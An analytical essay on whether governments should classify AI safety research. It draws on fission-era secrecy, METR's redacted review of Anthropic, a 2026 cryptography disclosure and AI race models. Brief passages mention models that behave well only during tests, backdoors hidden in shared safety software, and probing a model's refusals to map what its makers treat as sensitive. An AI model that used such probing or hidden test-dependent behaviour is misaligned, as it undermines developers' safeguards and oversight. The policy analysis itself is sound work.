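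Readers still learned METR's main conclusions. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It also included a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kinds of evidence were missing. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, while METR publicly concluded that it had seen none that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's readers were told in writing that something was missing and what it was about, whereas Flerov had to work out both for himself.

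Outsiders still had to guess what the hidden evidence showed. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. METR's notice doesn't really support this, because it describes much of the redacted evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations", about which both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain.

Anthropic's August risk report allows a rough check on such guesses, because it has a redacted public version and a private one that METR read. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the company's claims with non-public data. According to Brinsa, the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said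 the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In this case the hidden text was only slightly more worrying than the public version, so a guess that the redactions hid something dramatic would have been wrong.

Reactions were still strong. Mowshowitz wrote that the assessment had persuaded many people to expect faster progress. He changed his own mind only a little, because people at the companies had been saying much the same for months. He also backed a journalist's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

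In Britain, Liam Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to the company on 27 November asking for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

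It is hard to say how much of this the redactions caused. A finding that AI was doubling the pace of AI development would have interested Parliament even with all the evidence attached. But the redactions gave Byrne something specific to demand and critics a reason to suspect the company's motives.

The public knew about the cuts because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and to say whether its findings depended on them. METR's reviews of the February and August risk reports also include a statement about redactions, so regular readers now expect one. If a secrecy order forbade METR to mention cuts made under it, the statement would be missing or oddly worded. Some internet companies regularly announce that they have received no secret government orders, so that they can signal receiving one by dropping the announcement. METR doesn't seem to have had this in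 mind, but its notices could work the same way.

### The cryptography announcement

Anthropic normally publishes what its models find out about ciphers. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a version of the widely used cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publication let outsiders check the work. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and harder to check. Even if a computer has verified a proof, an expert may have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

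The company behaved differently when its models found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs how the news came out. In late November, rumours spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

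Two days later the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American systems to move faster to those same standards, known as post-quantum cryptography. The agency said in its notice, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Without that statement, a reader might have taken the notice for a routine reminder, since the agency's existing plan included a deadline of 1 January, which Otto (2026) mentions in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Eight technology companies backed the call that night, and British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

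On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect the post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the attack announced on Monday, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so nobody could look for a change in what they had been publishing at the time. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose, but did not mention any order forbidding them to say more.

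Outsiders could narrow down the missing name without any secret information. The post-quantum standards exist mainly to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of methods that computers commonly use to agree on keys and sign messages. If the remedy for a weakness is to adopt the replacements, the weakness is probably in what they replace. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and was more direct. In a post that Tsai quotes, his advice on what to assume covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", though he did not confirm where the flaw was. Both families are large, and the flaw could affect only some versions or key lengths.

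Other guesses were worse. A proof that P equals NP would threaten far more than RSA, but nothing in the companies' statement suggests that they had one. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity firms soared as investors tried to understand warnings that confused even security experts. On the day the NSA called for immediate acceleration, it also joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". By Saturday an American official was assuring reporters that bank accounts were safe and that people didn't need to hoard food.

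No one seems to have discovered the secret as Flerov did, by noticing that expected papers had not appeared. The rumours of late November concerned a different problem, and more likely arose from AI's published successes in mathematics than from a gap in the literature. Without the NSA's notice, outsiders might have learned nothing until they saw large companies replacing their encryption years ahead of schedule.

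The companies could keep the method secret, but they had to disclose the danger to get anyone else to switch. The same would be true of some AI safety research. If a laboratory found a flaw in a safeguard that every developer uses, it would have to warn the others, and a warning to that many people soon becomes public. If it found a better way to test its own models for deception, it would not have to warn anyone, and a classified paper on the method could stay secret for much longer.

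An AI model's refusals could also reveal what its makers consider sensitive. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A user could ask a model similar questions about twenty ciphers and note which ones it refuses to discuss. To prevent this, the companies would have to make the model refuse questions about all twenty.

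## What rivals would learn from the classification and how they might respond

Flerov could infer work on a bomb from the missing fission papers because a bomb was the one thing about fission that a country at war would badly want to hide. A government that noticed a gap in a rival's published AI safety research would find the reason harder to infer. The rival's scientists might have found a method for keeping powerful AI under control, evidence that current systems are dangerous, or safety techniques that also make AI more capable. Or officials might have applied a routine wartime rule when there was no discovery to hide. These explanations would leave much the same gap but call for different responses.

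The observing government could learn more from what the other country did next. If that country's companies began giving AI agents jobs they had previously thought too risky, the classified research would seem more likely to be a method for controlling AI. Cancelled releases would suggest that the research had found a danger, and a sudden improvement in products would suggest a technique that helps capability. If nothing changed, the rule was probably routine. These signs might take months to appear, though, and a government that fears falling behind may not wait for them.

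### A method of control

If the gap hid a working method of control, the most useful thing a rival could learn from it is that the problem can be solved. This is existence knowledge, which means knowing that somebody has found something without knowing how. It helps because researchers spread their effort over many ideas and give up on problems that look hopeless.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers might see twenty equally promising ways to control powerful AI and think there is a one in five chance that exactly one works. A laboratory with enough staff to pursue two of them has a 2 per cent chance of working on the right one. If it learns for certain that one of the twenty works, the chance rises to 10 per cent, and managers who were about to cut the budget have a reason to keep funding the work. If it also learns which one works, it can assign all its staff to it.

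Missing papers would leave the laboratory far from certain. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the gap hides a control method, and otherwise keeps its old estimate, its chance of being on the right track rises only from 2 to 4.4 per cent. Knowing that someone has found something also helps the laboratory less when the field is broader.

A rumour can redirect research quickly when the problem is well defined. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, Renmin University, Beijing, 2026) says OpenAI reported starting a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, and mathematicians had already stated exactly what a solution must prove. A research director who heard only of "something important in AI safety" would have far less to act on.

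The atomic bomb is the usual example of existence knowledge, but it supports the idea less well than one might expect. Girlando (2026), in *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre*, writes that President Truman mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, and that Stalin then told his advisers to speed up the Soviet project. But Stalin's spies had already told him much more, and he greatly expanded the programme only after Hiroshima.

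A rival that believed in a control method would probably look for it and send spies after it. If it succeeded, catastrophe would become less likely, because both countries could then control their systems. The danger is that, before then, the rival might expect the other country to build much stronger AI now that it could do so safely, and try to keep up without having the method. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Governments may behave differently from players in a game, and in the theoretical model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is only moderate or the country is not very capable.

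### Evidence of danger

Leading companies build their models in broadly similar ways, so a serious flaw in one country's systems may well exist in a rival's. A rival that guessed from missing papers that such a flaw had been found would have good reason to test its own systems and slow down until it understood the problem. But it would not know what to test for. If the flaw were, say, a tendency to behave well only during tests, ordinary tests would miss it. The rival would most likely carry on as before, and an accident there could harm the country that had kept the evidence secret.

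A rival might speed up, since a country that has found a danger may pause and let others overtake it. In standard investment theory, waiting is better when mistakes are costly and irreversible, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to artificial general intelligence in which the players press on however large the catastrophe would be. One possible explanation is that a catastrophe that hits everyone does a country the same harm whether it or its rival is responsible, so holding back protects a country only if its rival holds back too.

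Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, both companies race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, they cannot both race forever, because at least one would do better by changing course. These companies can stop, watch each other and start again, which makes restraint easier than in a contest to deploy first.

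Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the results give a strong reason not to classify evidence of danger. The companies in the model hold back because they know how large the risk is. If a country hides evidence of a high risk, its rival may keep racing because it still believes the risk is low.

### Safety work that aids capability

Some safety research makes AI more useful as well as safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. A rival that suspected a new technique of this kind would respond to the gap in publications as it would to any other sign of a technical lead, by searching for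 the technique, spying and speeding up its own work.

That would make catastrophe more likely if the rival took the extra effort away from safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing weakens the research meant to make a race safe. Some safety methods work only while models stay within a certain range of ability, and fierce competition encourages developers to assign both their people and their AI systems to capability work instead.

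A country benefits most clearly from keeping safety research secret when that research also improves performance, because publishing it would help a rival build stronger systems sooner. But if officials classified only those topics, a careful reader could tell from the gaps where to look.

### A routine rule

A rival would learn little about any discovery from a rule that covered all AI safety research from the first day of a war, and its best response would be to ignore the rule. But the rival cannot see the motive, and ignoring the missing papers may look riskier than searching for a discovery. Suppose it puts the chance that the rule is routine at 80 per cent. Missing a real discovery would cost it $10 billion, and a search certain to find one would cost $1 billion. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $2 billion, twice the cost of the search, so the rival would start looking even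 though it thought the rule was probably routine.

Governments also misread each other's caution. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that soldiers, intelligence analysts and scientists can disagree about this even within one government. A foreign observer could likewise have mistaken the American silence of 1940 for aggression.

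The rival might also classify its own safety research, and then neither country's scientists could check or build on the other's work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, make public debate about the risks harder, and hinder safety cooperation between the United States and China. If secrecy also encourages racing, a routine classification rule could make catastrophe more likely without hiding anything important.

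### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, creates a data hazard. A general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, creates an idea hazard, because a capable team may be able to work out the details.

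Bostrom also described an attention hazard, which can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has many ways of doing harm and must search for the best ones, so singling out a few makes the search easier. If a country's public discussions of defence concentrate on viruses, for example, its enemies may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon.

An adversary who discovers that someone is concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress it. A government that classifies a safety result therefore keeps the details from its rival, but may reveal which research is worth pursuing.

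This argument assumes an adversary who wants to do harm and has not yet decided where to search. It fits AI safety only partly, because a rival that noticed the missing papers might hire more people to work on controlling AI, which would do good. The extra attention would do harm if the rival instead looked for ways around other countries' safeguards. Bostrom also did not try to estimate how serious the hazards in his catalogue are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information, so the catalogue alone cannot justify secrecy.

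He also doubted that a leading country gains much from getting further ahead. Secrets may leak faster when the gap between two countries is larger, because the follower has more to learn. A country that was already far ahead could then speed up everybody's progress towards more destructive weapons without adding to its lead. If AI research leaks in the same way, slowing down might protect such a country better than racing ahead in secret.

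### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that teams racing to build AI can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

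Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Close races are dangerous because the leader can't take many precautions without risking defeat. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

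The formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this example, with full enmity, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. With less enmity and a smaller range of capabilities, that knowledge lowers the risk from 78 to 67 per cent. In both cases the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but no government can achieve this by classifying research because its own teams would still know how capable they are.

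In this model, a gap in publications matters if a rival can infer something from it about the other country's progress. If the gap made two countries think they were almost level, both might cut precautions, whereas if it revealed a large lead, the leader could be more careful. But each team in the model chooses only once, and the team with the best score always wins. Precautions also always slow a team down, so the model can't represent a discovery that makes AI safer without slowing development, which a government might be hiding. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

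Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replied in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* with a model that includes luck. The country with the better score is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a country a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88 per cent chance when it is 20. They found public knowledge safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, which meant above about 6 for the values they plotted. When luck matters a lot, two countries that know they are level have little to gain by cutting corners.

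Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The American air force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented a dangerous build-up. But when the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans correctly learned that their competitor was close, and they sped up. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. No one knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be, either.

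Fudenberg and Koh add an argument for openness that neither of these models can capture, because it depends on rivals reacting to each other over time. If companies can hide new capabilities until release, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain, since a company that breaks it can build a larger lead before anybody responds. Safety papers often describe what unreleased AI models can do. A government that classified these papers could make a slowdown harder to agree on, even if it never meant to hide its progress.

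### Arguments for secrecy and for sharing

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a case for restricting AI research, treating the Atomic Energy Act, the law behind American nuclear secrecy, as a ready precedent. A similar scheme could keep dangerous research from rogue actors even when private companies do the work. Supporters can also cite the race model, in which a leader with a comfortable margin can take more precautions. But the paper warns that such a scheme would have to be lawful, and that policymakers should consider the legal problems before they start regulating.

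Secrecy also lets mistakes go uncorrected, a problem Sergei Vavilov complained of in Soviet physics. This matters particularly for safety research, because a country that wrongly believed it could control its AI might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

People who favour sharing point to permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for them, because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Jeffrey Ding finds in *Keep your enemies safer* that the wider record of such help is mixed, and argues that whether a country can give it depends partly on the technology.

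A method for controlling AI might be much harder to separate from the system it controls. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They judge cooperation easiest on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems, and harder on infrastructure and testing models for dangerous abilities. RAND, an American policy institute, is more cautious. Its *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that the United States may, for its own sake, want to keep its competitors safer, but suggests that it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting.

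Chinese experts have taken part in similar discussions. Bucknall and colleagues describe a meeting at which Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a promising area for joint work. They also mention voluntary safety commitments that a think tank under China's industry ministry published and several leading Chinese developers signed. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, reports that Chinese and American experts met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, although rivalry had derailed official talks on the subject (NTI, 2026). This shows that Chinese specialists are willing to talk about shared dangers, but we can infer little from it about how their government would react if American safety papers stopped appearing.

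A government or company could publish its safety findings and restrict only what would help others build stronger AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers share a model or test records only with vetted outsiders who want to repeat the work. At another, they announce what they are withholding and why, and release it once the risk has fallen. The paper compares selective disclosure to the practice of drug companies, which publish their trial plans and the side effects they find but not how to make the drug. The comparison works well for a test of whether a model is dangerous, but less well for a control method if explaining the method would also show others how to make AI more capable.

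### Silence, announcement and private sharing

Secretly classifying a result gives a rival the least information, as long as nobody notices. It also leaves the rival unprotected, just as the secrecy around DES left the designers of other ciphers unprotected.

A country that announces a finding but withholds the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries in December 2026, tells its rivals outright that the finding exists. If the finding is evidence of danger, this is much better than silence, because others at least know to be careful. The effect is less certain if the finding is a control method. The announcement would encourage rivals to work on control, which is good, but it might also convince them that they are losing the race.

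Haotian Ding models this problem for a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger. Defenders use the warning to fix the problem, but a competitor may take it as a sign that the laboratory is advanced, and speed up. In the paper's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and speeding up is worthwhile if the competitor thinks the chance is above 60 per cent. If laboratories had to publish every finding, the competitor would always speed up. When they can choose, advanced laboratories issue a warning only 18 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for other laboratories, because they have more to lose if the competitor speeds up. A warning therefore comes from an advanced laboratory 60 per cent of the time, which is exactly the competitor's threshold, and the competitor speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings.

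When laboratories can also report confidentially to the defenders, the competitor speeds up after only about 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Even without that channel, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk as long as nobody pays laboratories to issue them. A laboratory also suffers from accidents, so it issues a warning only when the benefit of a repair outweighs the added danger from its competitor.

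In this model, silence never makes the competitor speed up, because laboratories usually have nothing to report. If a government suddenly stopped an established flow of papers, however, its silence could have that effect. The model also does not show what would happen if a country shared its findings with a rival, because the confidential reports go to people who can repair the damage and the competitor never sees them.

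Szilard's 1939 plan to circulate manuscripts privately covered only friendly laboratories. Sharing with an opponent would be harder, but it could protect both countries without informing everyone else. Evidence of danger is best suited to this kind of sharing, because the rival can run the same test on its own systems. A rival would be more suspicious of a method for controlling AI. Beria thought the British reports on the bomb might be a trap, and a government given such a method would be sensible to check it for a back door.

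A leading country might also offer a pact like the one analysed in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, because both countries prefer it to a race. When the rewards of leading are high, though, it works only if the gap between the countries is the right size.

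### Where the fission comparison fails

The Allies gained from German ignorance about fission, and sharing Anderson and Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon would not have made anyone in Britain or America safer. But a country that hides an AI safety result may be withholding something that would protect both it and its rival, since a system that escaped control in one country could do damage in the other. Permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, are a better comparison for such a result than the bomb.

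A country that can control powerful AI can also use it more boldly against its enemies. A control method would protect against accidents but not deliberate attacks, which it might make easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a method would reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by the rival's AI from 10 to 2 per cent, and that the country sharing it considers domination by the rival half as bad as a catastrophe. Sharing is then worthwhile if it raises the rival's chance of dominating by less than 16 percentage points. Governments that dislike each other more would accept a smaller increase, of only about 8 points if they see little difference between domination and catastrophe.

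Knowing that a safety method exists would also matter sooner than it did with the bomb. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points out that scientists worked out the bomb's foundations openly over decades, and that building it then took infrastructure on a scale only a government could supply. Even after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union needed four years to build its own. A safety method might consist of a few pages and some code. A rival that already had similar models and enough computing power could perhaps use it within weeks of finding or stealing it, so secrecy would be more valuable to the holder and harder to maintain.

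The bomb project had one secret that resembled an AI safety result. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and that he privately urged the American government to delay until physicists had done more calculations. The team showed that this was very unlikely, although some members worried until the first test in July 1945. If the calculations had shown that it was likely, the Americans would have had a strong reason to share them with Germany and the Soviet Union.
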